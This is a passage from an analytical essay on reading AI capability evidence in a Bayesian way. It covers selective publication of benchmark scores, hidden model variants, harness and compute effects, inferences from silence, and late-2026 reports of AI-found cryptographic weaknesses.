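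A forecaster who wants to know whether Mythos is far ahead of other models also has to consider whether those models could have found the same flaws. Old or badly maintained networks might be easy targets for any good model. If a model far ahead of its rivals would have a 90% chance of finding flaws within hours, and an ordinary frontier model a 60% chance, the likelihood ratio is only 1.5, even if the forecaster is certain that Mythos found them.

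More than 100 cybersecurity experts and executives told the administration in a letter that the Mythos models were "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good". They wanted the government to lift its restrictions on the models, so they had a reason to play down the danger. But many said they regularly used other models for security work, which gave them some basis for the comparison.

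Tests that outsiders can examine give them better evidence. The International Business Times reported that Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150, whose code is public, while testing Mythos. AISI found that the model completed an attack on a simulated network in three of ten attempts. That result is more useful than Warner's remark for judging whether the model can complete an attack, because AISI disclosed how often the model failed.

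## Results that developers choose to publish

AISI published Mythos Preview's seven failures along with its three successes. A developer that ran the same test could have announced only that its model had completed the attack. That announcement would have been true, but it would have been selective disclosure, in which a party knows more than it publishes and chooses what to show.

Suppose a forecaster wants to know whether a model completes AISI's range 30% of the time or only 5% (illustrative figures). Three successes in ten attempts favour 30% by about 25 to 1, or 14 decibans. One success in a single attempt favours it by 6 to 1. If the developer made ten attempts and would have announced any success, its announcement favours 30% by only 2.4 to 1, because a model with a 5% success rate would still have a 40% chance of succeeding at least once.

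How much a published result should change a forecast depends, as with an insider's statement to a reporter, on how probable its publication was under each hypothesis. To judge that, the forecaster has to know or guess how the developer chose what to publish.

A well-known game-show puzzle illustrates the same point. A car is behind one of three doors. You pick door 1, and the host opens door 3, which has no car behind it. The chance that the car is behind door 2 depends on how the host chose which door to open.

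| How the host behaves | Chance of this if the car is behind door 2 | Chance of this if it is behind door 1 | Probability of door 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always opens another door that he knows has no car | 1 | 1/2 | 67% |
| Opens one of the other two doors at random | 1/2 | 1/2 | 50% |
| Opens an empty door only if you have picked the car | 0 | 1/2 | 0% |

You see the same empty space behind door 3 each time.

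### Publishing the best of several scores

Suppose a developer tests N equally good variants of a model and publishes only the highest score. Each score is the true value plus a random error with a standard deviation of σ. If Φ(x) is the chance that one error is below x standard deviations, the chance that all N are below it is

Φ(x)^N

With 27 variants, the highest error has a 50% chance of exceeding 1.95σ, and its average is about 2σ. The average is 0.56σ for two variants, 1.54σ for ten and 2.25σ for 50, so the first few extra variants inflate the score most.

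If the forecaster knows N and σ, she can subtract the expected inflation. Usually she doesn't know N, and that can make the evidence useless. Suppose a new model scores 20 points above its rival, σ is 10 points, and the rival's score has no error. She is comparing two possibilities, a true lead of 20 points and no lead.

| What the developer did | Likelihood ratio for a true lead of 20 | Weight in decibans |
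|---|---|---|
| Tested one variant | 7.4 | +8.7 |
| Published the best of ten | 1/56 | −17.5 |
| Equal chance of either | 0.8 | −0.8 |

The second row is negative because ten variants with a true lead of 20 points would probably have produced a best score about 35 points ahead. Luck alone would produce a best score only 20 points ahead if there were no true lead. If she thinks the two procedures are equally likely, she learns almost nothing from the published lead about which hypothesis is true.

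### *The Leaderboard Illusion*

Chatbot Arena is a public leaderboard on which users enter a prompt, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. A statistical model turns the votes into scores. A model that leads another by 20 points wins about 53% of the votes between them. Willison (2025), in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*, wrote that people were using these scores to judge billions of dollars of investment.

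In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) audited the Arena using data on 2 million of its contests, covering 243 models from 42 providers between January 2024 and April 2025. They found that some developers tested many variants privately and did not have to publish the scores. Meta had 27 private variants on the main leaderboard in the run-up to its Llama 4 release, and Google had 10 in the first quarter of 2025.

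To see how much luck alone could affect scores, the team submitted two identical copies of one model without telling the Arena. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. The margins of error were about 21 points either way. If these are 95% intervals, the standard error is about 11 points, and a 17-point gap between identical models is unremarkable. With that much noise, the highest-scoring of 27 equally good variants would score about 22 points too high on average.

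The paper also includes a simulation, which gives a much larger effect. According to one passage, testing 10 variants raises the best score by about 100 points, but according to another, testing 20 raises it by about 50. These can't both describe the same simulation. For 10 variants to raise the best score by 100 points, their scores would need a standard deviation of about 65 points, six times the noise in the team's own experiment.

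LMArena, which operates the Arena, objected to this in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It pointed out that the simulation's variance was an arbitrary choice, and put the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. That implies a σ of about 5 points, perhaps because LMArena assumed more votes per variant than the identical copies received. LMArena added that the bias disappears as new users vote, which is right in principle. If half the votes behind a score arrived after the developer chose the variant, the bias is half as large. LMArena promised that if a developer had tested more than ten models in parallel, it would label scores "provisional" until 2,000 new votes had arrived.

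Both sides have an interest in the result, since many of the paper's authors worked for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and the operator was defending its own product. But the identical copies and the operator's estimate both suggest that luck adds about 10 to 25 points, even with dozens of variants.

Real variants also differ in quality, so choosing the best one can produce a real improvement. Singh and colleagues tested two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1059 and 1097, and that gap is harder to put down to luck. If the variants' true scores have a standard deviation of τ, the share of the winner's apparent advantage that is real is, on average,

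τ² / (τ² + σ²)

With τ and σ both at 11 points, the best of 27 variants would score about 31 points above the average one, and about half of that lead would be real. LMArena sees finding the best variant as part of what a benchmark is for. But users benefit only if the developer releases the variant it tested, and the audit found no guarantee of that. Meta denied inflating Llama 4's results by testing an internal version, but its former chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, later said the company had "fudged" them.

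An outsider rarely knows how many variants a developer tried. In *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, Yang and Chen (2026) therefore calculate how many hidden tries there could have been for a published lead to remain statistically significant. Variants of one model tend to get the same questions right, so 27 of them give fewer chances of a lucky score than 27 unrelated models would. In their examples, 27 variants count as 5 to 19 independent tries. At the usual 5% significance level, a lead would then have to be about 2.3 to 2.8 standard errors, compared with 1.6 for a single test.

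They applied this to 394 claims on another leaderboard that one model was better than the model ranked just below it. In 391 of these, the lead was too small to be convincing even if the developer had tested only one variant. One of the other three stopped being convincing with as few as three hidden variants. Forecasters can therefore ignore most differences between neighbouring ranks without working out how many variants each developer tested.

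### o3 and the 25%

A developer can also choose the conditions of a test. In December 2024 OpenAI announced o3, a model that reasons at length before answering, and said it had solved just over 25% of the problems in FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics. Earlier models had solved less than 2%, according to Fortune (2025). In April 2025 Epoch AI, which built the benchmark, tested the released model and got about 10%, as Crouse (2025) reported in *OpenAI's o3*.

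OpenAI had tested a prerelease version of o3. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* adds that OpenAI may have used better software around the model or more computing power, and that OpenAI's 180 problems were a different set from Epoch's 290. No outsider can say how much each difference contributed to the gap between the two scores. *OpenAI's o3 claimed 25%, independent test says "try 10"* (Gülen, 2025) reports that OpenAI's published results had also included a lower score that matched Epoch's, so an attentive reader could have seen the range in December.

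Forecasters should have relied on the lower number to predict what customers would be able to do in the spring, but they had some reason to use the higher one to predict what OpenAI could do internally, with money to spend on each problem. ARC Prize, a foundation that tests models on unfamiliar puzzles, confirmed that computing power made a difference to the preview version of o3. The model scored 76% on one of the foundation's benchmarks with a limit on computing and 88% without it.

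Both FrontierMath scores are now out of date. In June 2026 Epoch AI released a new version of the benchmark that addressed errors in 42% of the problems, and by September OpenAI had reported 97.6% for GPT-6 Astra on the hardest tier. The 25% score overstated what the released o3 could do, but a forecaster who dismissed it as hype would have misjudged the progress of later models more than one who accepted it.

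### Astra's two scores

A harness is the software around a model that controls what the model remembers and which tools it can use. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for two harnesses on ARC-AGI-3, a set of simple games whose rules a player has to work out. Under the standard harness, which is the same for every developer, Astra could carry forward only the notes it wrote, and its best score was 62.7%. Under the other harness, the model's hidden reasoning stayed available from one move to the next, and summaries replaced the older parts of long sessions. Astra scored 99.9% with this harness, at a lower cost.

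The harness affected the score more than reasoning effort did. With reasoning effort set to "none", Astra still scored 96.7% under the second harness. The 99.9% was also the best of six settings, but picking the best added little to the score, because the other five settings scored between 96.7% and 98.6%.

Many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* explains that Sol's score came from the standard harness, and admits that the site's own launch coverage had made the same comparison. Astra scored 62.7% on that harness, so the comparison exaggerated an improvement that was still very large.

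The lower score can also mislead. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), published five weeks before Astra's release, reports that Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3% when the company turned on retained reasoning and summaries. ChatGPT uses both settings, and any customer can turn them on. OpenAI had an obvious interest in the higher number, but it is right that a test that makes a model forget its reasoning after every move will underestimate what people can do with it. ARC Prize now publishes both results. The standard one is better for comparing developers, and the other is better for judging what Astra can do in use.

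### More computing per question

Even with the same model and harness, the score can depend on how much computing the tester allows. Testers usually set the limit in tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) at AISI compared six models' scores at typical published limits with their scores at much higher ones. The models were released between May 2025 and March 2026.

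| Benchmark | Typical limit (tokens) | Higher limit (tokens) | Average gain (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medicine) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

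The 11.7-point gain on FrontierMath has a margin of 11 points either way. The team used only 12 of the problems, so the gain is about one and a half extra problems per model. Still, the table shows why a forecaster can't apply the same correction for computing budget across benchmarks. Raising the limit tenfold helped a good deal in mathematics, while raising it more than 600-fold did almost nothing for the medical questions.

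McFadyen and colleagues also let the models submit many answers and generally counted a task as solved if any answer was right. On Humanity's Last Exam, resubmitting added 25 points when the model received feedback on whether each answer was correct, and 9 points when it didn't. The larger gain is weak evidence of how well the model would do for a user who doesn't already know the answer. It is more relevant to tasks such as hacking, where an attacker can see whether an attempt has worked.

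Newer models generally made better use of large budgets. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models stopped improving early, while most of the later ones were still improving at higher limits. Testers who set a low limit may therefore underestimate the newest models most, which would make the trend look slower than it is. Epoch's current version of FrontierMath stops each run at 1 million tokens, so its independent scores may have this problem too.

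### Reasons to overstate and to understate

Developers mostly want high scores on general benchmarks. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, mentions customers, recruits and a possible stock-market listing in 2027 as reasons. OpenAI stated in a disclaimer in its launch post that Astra's scores were "the maximum at any effort".

Forlini compared archived copies of the post and found that several numbers had changed after OpenAI published it. Astra's reported hallucination rate (how often it makes things up) fell from 4.2% to 2% and later went back up. The FrontierMath score of Anthropic's Fable 5.1 went from 87.8% to 78% and then to 83%. Other changes favoured Anthropic. OpenAI said most evaluation results vary by a few percentage points depending on the exact model version, the software and the run. If so, a forecaster should ignore leads of a few points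 in such a post, whatever the company's motives were.

A low score on a test of dangerous capabilities may be more convenient for the developer. When OpenAI released o3, its own safety group reviewed the company's tests and decided that the model did not reach the "High" level for biological and chemical risks, cybersecurity or AI self-improvement. A higher rating would have brought demands for stronger safeguards. Under the 2026 executive order, a high score on the government's cyber tests can also bring a model into the review process. A developer may also want to keep rivals from learning how well a new training method works.

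Testers can get a low score without falsifying anything by stopping early. Suppose, for illustration, that a model that can help with a dangerous task has a 10% chance of failing a thorough test and a 60% chance of failing a hasty one, while a model that can't help has a 98% chance of failing either. A reported failure is then about 10 decibans of evidence against the capability if the test was thorough, but only about 2 if it was hasty.

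The correction for selective disclosure can therefore raise or lower a capability estimate. Even dangerous capabilities can be good advertising, as when Anthropic described Mythos as far ahead of other models in cybersecurity. For each result, a forecaster should ask which answer the developer would have preferred and how much freedom it had to get it. A published score that goes against the developer's interest needs less correction and may need none.

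### What independent replication adds

A new test of the published model removes the luck that came from picking the best score. In the example with the 20-point lead, if an outside tester measured the chosen variant again with the same σ and also found a lead of 20, that result would provide the full 8.7 decibans. The forecaster wouldn't need to know how many variants the developer had tried.

Outside testers can also check whether a developer had an unfair advantage. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* acknowledges that OpenAI commissioned 300 of the problems and could see them and their solutions, except for a set that Epoch held back. Epoch's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, believed OpenAI had reported o3's score accurately, but The Decoder quoted him as saying that Epoch "can't vouch for it" until it had tested the model on the held-back problems.

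A later check of this kind found no sign that OpenAI's access to problems had helped its model. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro solved 8 of the 48 hardest problems at least once in two runs. Five of the eight were among the 20 that OpenAI couldn't see, and three were among the 28 it could. If OpenAI had trained the model on the answers, the model should have done better on the 28, though eight solved problems are too few to rule out a small advantage. Each run solved only six problems, so counting every problem solved in either run raised the score from 13% to 17%.

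Independent organisations still have to choose what to test. When Astra came out, the testing firm Artificial Analysis gave it 61 on an index that combines many benchmarks, the same as its predecessor and five points behind Fable 5.1. The firm rebuilt the index within days, and by 7 September Astra was tied with Fable 5.1 for first place on the new version. Astra's position depended on the mix of tasks, even though no developer had chosen that mix.

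Outsiders can also replicate results only for models and settings they can access. Epoch could test the version of o3 that OpenAI sold in April 2025, but not the prerelease version that had scored 25% in December 2024.

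## What silence and partial official statements show

Developers and agencies often publish no result, or confirm that they have found something but refuse to describe it. Such silence has a likelihood ratio, like any other evidence.

### The weight of not seeing something

Suppose that if a capability existed, a forecaster would have seen some sign of it by now with probability d. If it didn't exist, she might still have seen a false sign, with probability f. The likelihood ratio of seeing nothing is then

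(1 − d) / (1 − f)

When false alarms are negligible, f is close to zero and silence multiplies the odds of the capability by 1 − d.

| Chance of a visible sign (d) | Weight of silence in decibans | A prior of 20% becomes | A prior of 50% becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | −0.2 | 19% | 49% |
| 0.3 | −1.5 | 15% | 41% |
| 0.6 | −4 | 9% | 29% |
| 0.9 | −10 | 2% | 9% |

People who disagree about what silence shows usually disagree about d. It is easy to overestimate because someone has to talk about the capability, and the forecaster then has to find the report and understand it. If, for illustration, there is a 60% chance that employees would talk within a year and a 50% chance that she would find and understand the report if they did, d is only 0.3. For a model that finished training last week, d is close to zero.

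A long silence is also weaker evidence than it seems that a developer has no secret. Suppose, for illustration, that a developer with a secret is equally likely to be leaky, with a 20% chance of letting it out each year, or tight-lipped, with a 1% chance. A forecaster who applied the average of 10.5% a year for ten years would put the chance of continued silence at 33%. The correct figure is 51%, because a developer that has kept a secret for five years is probably tight-lipped.

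If there are no false alarms, silence is at least as likely without a capability as with it, so it can't be evidence that the capability exists. The CIA was therefore wrong to treat years of failed searches in Iraq as a sign of hidden weapons. Silence can favour a capability only when the missing item, such as a reassuring test result, would have been more likely to appear if the capability didn't exist.

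### Why silence can be bad news

In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately argued that a seller who says nothing about a product's quality reveals that it is bad. Their argument also applies to an AI developer that withholds a test score.

Suppose the score could be anything from 0 to 100, with every value equally likely. If no developer published, outsiders would guess 50. A developer with a score above 50 would then gain by publishing, so outsiders would conclude that a silent developer had scored below 50, and guess 25. Every developer above 25 would then publish, and the guess would fall to 12.5. This continues until only a developer with a score of zero has no reason to publish.

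The argument needs several premises, and AI developers often violate them:

- The developer has a score, and outsiders know that it does. Often they don't know whether it ran the test.
- It can prove a true score and can't pass off a false one. An outside tester can check a released model, but nobody outside can check most unreleased ones.
- Publishing costs nothing. In practice, a result can show rivals which methods work, or show attackers where to look.
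- Outsiders know which scores the developer wants them to believe in. This is plausible for mathematics, where everyone wants to look good. For a test of hacking ability, a developer worried about regulation may prefer a low score, and its silence would then suggest a high one.
- Outsiders follow the reasoning all the way down. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, found in laboratory experiments that people were not suspicious enough of others who stayed silent.

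Ronald Dye, an accounting scholar, showed in 1985 what happens without the first premise. Suppose the developer has a score with probability p, and outsiders can't tell whether it has one. A developer with a low score can now hide among those that never ran the test. It will publish only if its score is above some threshold x, and x must equal the average that outsiders expect from a silent developer. With scores measured from 0 to 1, this gives

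x = [(1 − p) × 1/2 + p × x × x/2] / [(1 − p) + p × x]

The top line adds up the developers with no score, whose models average 1/2, and those hiding a score below x, which average x/2. The solution is

x = √(1 − p) / (1 + √(1 − p))

| Chance that the developer has a score | Outsiders' estimate after silence | Chance that a silent developer is hiding a score |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 41 out of 100 | 29% |
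| 90% | 24 | 68% |
| 99% | 9 | 90% |

If outsiders think it's a coin toss whether the developer ran the test, silence lowers their estimate only from 50% to 41%. Even if they think there's a 90% chance the developer ran it, the estimate stays well above zero. Forecasters should therefore find out whether the developer normally runs that test before drawing conclusions from a missing result.

### Silence under a ban

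CAISI's silence since June says almost nothing about any particular model, because the White House told it to stop publishing all its assessments.

Suppose that, when free to choose, an agency publishes 90% of its reassuring results and 30% of its alarming ones (illustrative figures). If it publishes nothing about a model that it has tested, the likelihood ratio in favour of an alarming result is 0.7/0.1 = 7, or 8.5 decibans. Under a ban, the agency publishes nothing in either case, so the ratio is 1. If a forecaster is only 80% sure that a ban is in force, the ratio is

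(0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.7) / (0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.1) = 1.15

or 0.6 decibans. Intelligence agencies make use of this when they refuse to confirm or deny a story. The refusal gives nothing away only if they also use it for stories that are false.

A decision to impose a ban can be evidence about the whole field, because officials are more likely to order one if they have just seen an alarming result. But they might also order one out of general caution, and a ban imposed in June can't reflect what a model did in a test in October.

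### Flerov and the missing fission papers

Early in 1942, the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov correctly inferred a secret weapons programme from silence in the scientific journals. He had helped to discover that uranium atoms sometimes split without any outside cause. According to David Holloway's *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), Flerov was serving in the air force when he visited a university library in Voronezh to see how foreign scientists had responded to the discovery. He found no response, and no papers on nuclear fission at all. The leading nuclear physicists weren't publishing on other subjects either. Flerov concluded that the Americans were working on a bomb, and in April he wrote to Stalin.

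The value of d was high. Physicists had published about a hundred papers on fission in 1939 alone, so an ordinary lull could not explain the absence of new ones. The American journals were also still printing other physics papers. If the war had closed the journals, Flerov could have inferred nothing from the missing fission papers.

He still had to consider whether the physicists had stopped publishing because they were working on radar or other weapons. If the chance of finding no fission papers was 90% with a secret bomb programme and 30% with a general move to war work (illustrative figures), the likelihood ratio was only 3. The rest of his confidence had to come from his prior, and he knew better than most people that a bomb might be possible.

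Flerov was right about the secrecy, but it had begun before there was much to hide. In 1940, when the American project was still small, American physicists set up a committee to hold back papers on fission, largely because some of them feared helping Germany. So the missing papers showed that well-informed people took the idea of a bomb seriously, but not that they were close to building one. It's also unclear how much difference Flerov's letter made, because Soviet spies had already obtained British reports on the subject in 1941.

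### Secret discoveries in cryptography

Intelligence agencies have kept mathematical discoveries secret for decades. James Ellis of GCHQ, Britain's signals-intelligence agency, showed by 1970 that two people could communicate secretly without first sharing a key. His colleagues Clifford Cocks and Malcolm Williamson found practical ways to do it in 1973 and 1974. Academics in the United States published the same ideas, now called public-key cryptography, in 1976 and 1977. GCHQ did not disclose its work until 1997.

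If such a secret had a 5% chance of leaking each year (an illustrative figure), four years of silence would have weighed only −0.9 decibans. Anyone who argued in 1976 that the agencies couldn't have public-key cryptography, because someone would have heard about it, was using far too high a value of d. AI developers leak more than GCHQ did, because their staff change jobs often and they make money by selling what they build.

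The other famous case is differential cryptanalysis, a method of breaking a cipher by comparing how it scrambles pairs of slightly different messages. Eli Biham and Adi Shamir published it around 1990. In 1994 Don Coppersmith of IBM disclosed that his team had known the method by 1974, when they were designing the cipher that became the US Data Encryption Standard. They built the cipher to resist the attack and, after discussions with the NSA, kept their design rules secret to avoid revealing the method.

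Outsiders had noticed the secrecy in the 1970s, and some suspected that the NSA had planted a weakness in the cipher. They were right that the agency was hiding knowledge, but wrong about its purpose. The agency would have wanted to keep the design rules secret whether they concealed a weakness or a defence, so outsiders couldn't tell which it was from the secrecy.

These examples are a biased sample, because historians can describe only the secrets that came out. Nobody has counted the occasions when outsiders suspected a secret and there was none.

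### Anthropic's lattice papers

Most internet encryption still relies on two kinds of mathematical problem, factoring very large numbers (used in RSA) and problems involving points on an elliptic curve. A large quantum computer could solve both, so NIST has issued "post-quantum" standards based on other mathematics. Two of them, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, rely on lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions.

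In late November 2026, hints from people who seemed to know something set off rumours of a breakthrough. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic's AI finds a theoretical way to attack quantum-resistant encryption* (2026) reports that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote of an upcoming advance in code-breaking theory that would not endanger systems in use. Two days later, an Anthropic security engineer linked to the website of a new group of independent cryptographers. Some people speculated that AI was about to settle P versus NP, the question of whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose answer it can quickly check. Aaronson's hint was already evidence against such a dramatic result.

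On 30 November Anthropic published four papers on results it had found using unreleased Claude models. One describes a quantum algorithm for attacking some lattice problems. The Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) calls the scale of the attack "galactic". Even against the smallest versions of the two standards, it would take far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations, vastly more than older methods need. The attack improves relative to those methods as the lattice's blocks get larger, but the standards keep the block size fixed and add blocks to increase security. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, also concluded that the algorithm does not break lattice-based cryptography.

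The group also welcomed Anthropic's report of a failed search. The company said it had found no better attack that runs on ordinary computers against mainstream lattice systems, and no better quantum attack on lattices without the extra structure that makes the standards efficient. How reassuring this is depends on d, the chance that Anthropic's search would have found such an attack if one existed. As an illustration, a forecaster who gave a 10% chance that an attack for ordinary computers exists should lower it to about 7% if d is 0.3 and to about 1% if d is 0.9. The group asked AI companies to report what they tried, which systems withstood the attacks and how much effort they spent on each system, which is the information outsiders need to estimate d.

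### The NSA warning of 2 December

Two days after Anthropic's papers came out, the NSA announced that AI companies had told the government about new findings that weaken some of the encryption people use today. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, report that the agency urged the operators of classified and military networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum encryption. In a joint statement with two other US cybersecurity offices the same day, the NSA said that recent AI advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat" to the affected cryptography.

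Neither statement named a company or an algorithm, or gave the cost of an attack. In its accompanying guidance, the NSA told operators to remove several encryption methods not on its approved list for their systems, but didn't say anyone had broken them. The guidance left the lattice standards unchanged and allowed 3,072-bit RSA as a stopgap.

Eight technology companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Apple, issued a statement supporting the guidance, but it didn't describe a discovery either. Matthew Prince, chief executive of the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, said more in an online post, quoted in an Associated Press report carried by WPXI: "Yes, we were briefed on something. Yes, it's a big deal." He added that he couldn't give all the details yet.

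A US official told the Wall Street Journal that the warning concerned a different discovery from the one in the lattice papers, according to the Hindustan Times' *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances*. Many readers had assumed that it was about those papers. The official wouldn't say which companies had made the discovery. The unchanged lattice standards support the official's account, since the NSA would hardly have told people to hurry towards encryption that it had just learned was weak. The investor Nic Carter drew a similar conclusion that day. The Block's *NSA urges faster post-quantum shift as crypto weighs Anthropic's lattice research* (2026) quotes him as suggesting either a faster way for ordinary computers to attack the older systems or a general worry about lattices.

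### Weighing the statements

The possibilities on 2 December ranged from no new discovery to a cheap way to read much of the internet's traffic. The table gives illustrative figures for four of them. Each middle column shows how likely a statement would be if the hypothesis were true, given the statements to its left.

| What the companies had disclosed to the government | Prior | NSA's warning | No "immediate and widespread threat" | Not the lattice papers | "Briefed on something", no details | Posterior |
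|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the lattice results | 70% | 5% | 40% | 5% | 10% | under 1% |
| An attack on current encryption, far too slow to carry out | 22% | 30% | 50% | 60% | 30% | 43% |
| An attack that a rich state could carry out on some of it | 7% | 60% | 50% | 60% | 60% | 55% |
| A cheap attack on much of it | 1% | 60% | 10% | 60% | 60% | 2% |

The warning alone would raise the probability of a cheap attack from 1% to 4%, and the reassurance would bring it back to about 1%. Officials might have offered the same reassurance during a real emergency to prevent panic, so the table lists the chance of reassurance under that hypothesis as 10% instead of zero.

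The reassurance does less to separate the two middle hypotheses. The phrase "immediate and widespread" still allows for a threat that is immediate but narrow, or widespread but years away. If the agencies wanted above all to calm people and could truthfully have said that there was no practical threat, Grossman and Milgrom's argument implies that they would have said so. The Block's *'A complete nothingburger'* (2026) reported that Anthropic had used much stronger words about its lattice results, saying that they "do not have practical, real-world consequences for today's security systems". But the agencies also wanted organisations to hurry, so they had reason not to sound too comforting. The table therefore gives both hypotheses the same 50%.

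The missing details are more informative. Anthropic published its impractical lattice attack in full the same week, yet nobody would describe the other discovery. The silence looks selective, which suggests that the undisclosed attack is closer to being usable. But the ratio in the table is only 2, because the government may have demanded secrecy about anything that touched encryption in current use, even if the attack was slow.

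Prince's post and the companies' statement also count as one item of evidence. The companies jointly backed the government's guidance, and some may have known only what they heard in a briefing. A forecaster who treated the eight signatories as independent sources, each with a likelihood ratio of 2, would multiply her odds by 256.

### Reading the guidance for clues

Wang (2026) points out in the blog post *Did AI rediscover a cryptographic attack NSA had known since 2015?* that the guidance's list of acceptable stopgaps includes 384-bit elliptic curves but omits the 256-bit ones that were long the default in Chrome, Signal and WhatsApp. Because of this omission, Wang suspects that the companies found a weakness in 256-bit curves and that the NSA already knew about it.

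The omission alone is almost no evidence of a new discovery, because the list dates from 2015 and would lack 256-bit curves whatever the companies found in 2026. Wang also reports that Chrome is dropping certificates that use a 256-bit curve. This is better evidence, because Google signed the companies' statement and may know what the discovery was.

Wang's claim about the NSA relies on the agency's behaviour in 2015, when it dropped 256-bit curves, brought RSA back and advised suppliers not to spend much on switching to elliptic curves. The agency attributed the advice to progress in quantum computing. Wang objects that quantum computers threaten RSA too. The history of differential cryptanalysis makes secret knowledge plausible, but also shows how easily outsiders can misread an unexplained choice. The NSA may have wanted to spare suppliers the cost of two changes in a row.

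Wang also reasons from silence, arguing that the NSA probably has no better attack on lattices because Anthropic's models would have found it. This assumes that d is close to 1. If the models had a 70% chance of finding an attack that the NSA knew, their failure to find it would shift the odds by about −5 decibans, which is useful evidence but well short of proof.

The stopgaps are evidence against the worst cases, because the NSA would be unlikely to recommend 3,072-bit RSA if it knew of a practical attack on it. But we can infer little from this about 256-bit curves, which the guidance doesn't recommend.

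### What the companies confirmed on 5 December

Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed that the government's warning referred to their discoveries. They said in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026) that researchers at each company, while testing unreleased models, had discovered flaws in certain encryption methods used online. These flaws lie in the mathematics behind the methods, leave the post-quantum standards untouched and have nothing to do with the lattice papers.

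The official the Wall Street Journal quoted was therefore right, and a forecaster can drop the hypothesis that the warning concerned only lattices. The companies still didn't name the algorithm, publish their methods or say exactly when they made the discoveries. They said the weaknesses posed no "immediate threat to the public", but they had consulted the government on what to disclose, so their statement adds little to the agencies' reassurance. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes the companies' and the administration's statements that day as coordinated, after a week in which the price of Bitcoin plunged.

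The companies' own plans are more informative. They are bringing forward the migration of their systems from several years away to the first half of 2027, with critical systems earlier. They would have less reason to accept that disruption if the attack were far too slow to run, though they might do so if they expected it to improve quickly. If, for illustration, the chance of such a plan is 60% given an attack that a rich state could carry out, 40% given one that is far too slow and 30% given a cheap one, the probabilities of these three kinds of attack become about 65%, 34% and 1%.

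Those percentages depend heavily on the prior. Taken together, the statements favour a usable but expensive attack over an impractical one by about 6 to 1, or 8 decibans. A reader who began at 10 to 1 in favour of the impractical attack should still favour it, at about 5 to 3.

### What the discoveries imply about mathematical ability

The same evidence can have very different effects on estimates of the danger to encryption and of AI models' mathematical ability. Even a brilliant model will find no flaw in a sound cipher, while a moderately good one might find a flaw that people had overlooked in another. The lattice attack poses no practical danger, but it is good evidence that models can contribute new mathematics on problems that specialists have studied for years.

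By December there was already plenty of such evidence. The Information's *OpenAI's Math Breakthroughs Rattle Cryptography Leaders* reported that OpenAI's release of more than 300 mathematical results had alarmed some leading cryptographers. The Cryptography Incident Review Group also mentions that OpenAI had refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a well-known conjecture about how long certain logic problems must take to solve. A forecaster who knew this should already have been confident that the best models could do original mathematics, so the NSA's warning should have changed her views on encryption more than her views on mathematics.

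The 5 December statement does give her some evidence about how reliably models find such weaknesses, because two companies succeeded. Suppose models of this generation had either a 10% or a 50% chance of finding a weakness in a serious search (illustrative figures). If the two searches were independent, the chance of both succeeding would be 1% or 25%, so the evidence would favour the higher figure by 25 to 1. The real ratio is probably much lower. One company may have searched harder after hearing that the other had found something, and the companies do not say that they found the same weakness.

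They also don't say how many systems their models failed to break, or how much of the work their researchers did. A company could have signed the same statement whether its model broke a cipher alone on the first attempt or broke one after failing on fifty, with experts guiding it at every step.

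## How far unreleased models are ahead of public ones

Anthropic and OpenAI found the cryptographic weaknesses while testing models that the public couldn't use. An outsider estimating what AI can do today has to start from public models and adjust upward for the better ones inside the companies. The size of the adjustment depends mainly on the release lag, the time between when a developer first has a model and when it releases the model to the public. Outsiders know only a few of these lags, and the figures don't all measure the same thing.

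### What the known lags measure

| Model | Start | End | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | End of pretraining | Public release, March 2023 | About 7 months |
| o1 | First reports of Q*, November 2023 | Public release, September 2024 | About 10 months |
| Claude Mythos Preview | First wide internal use, 24 February 2026 | Published test results, 7 April 2026 | 42 days |
| GPT-6 Astra | First published results, 1 August 2026 | Public release, early September 2026 | About a month |

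The figures for GPT-4 and o1 come from Buck's essay *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?*, on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit. After pretraining, the long first stage of training in which a model learns to predict text, OpenAI still had to turn GPT-4 into a usable assistant and test it. For part of those seven months, GPT-4 therefore lacked some of the abilities it had at release.

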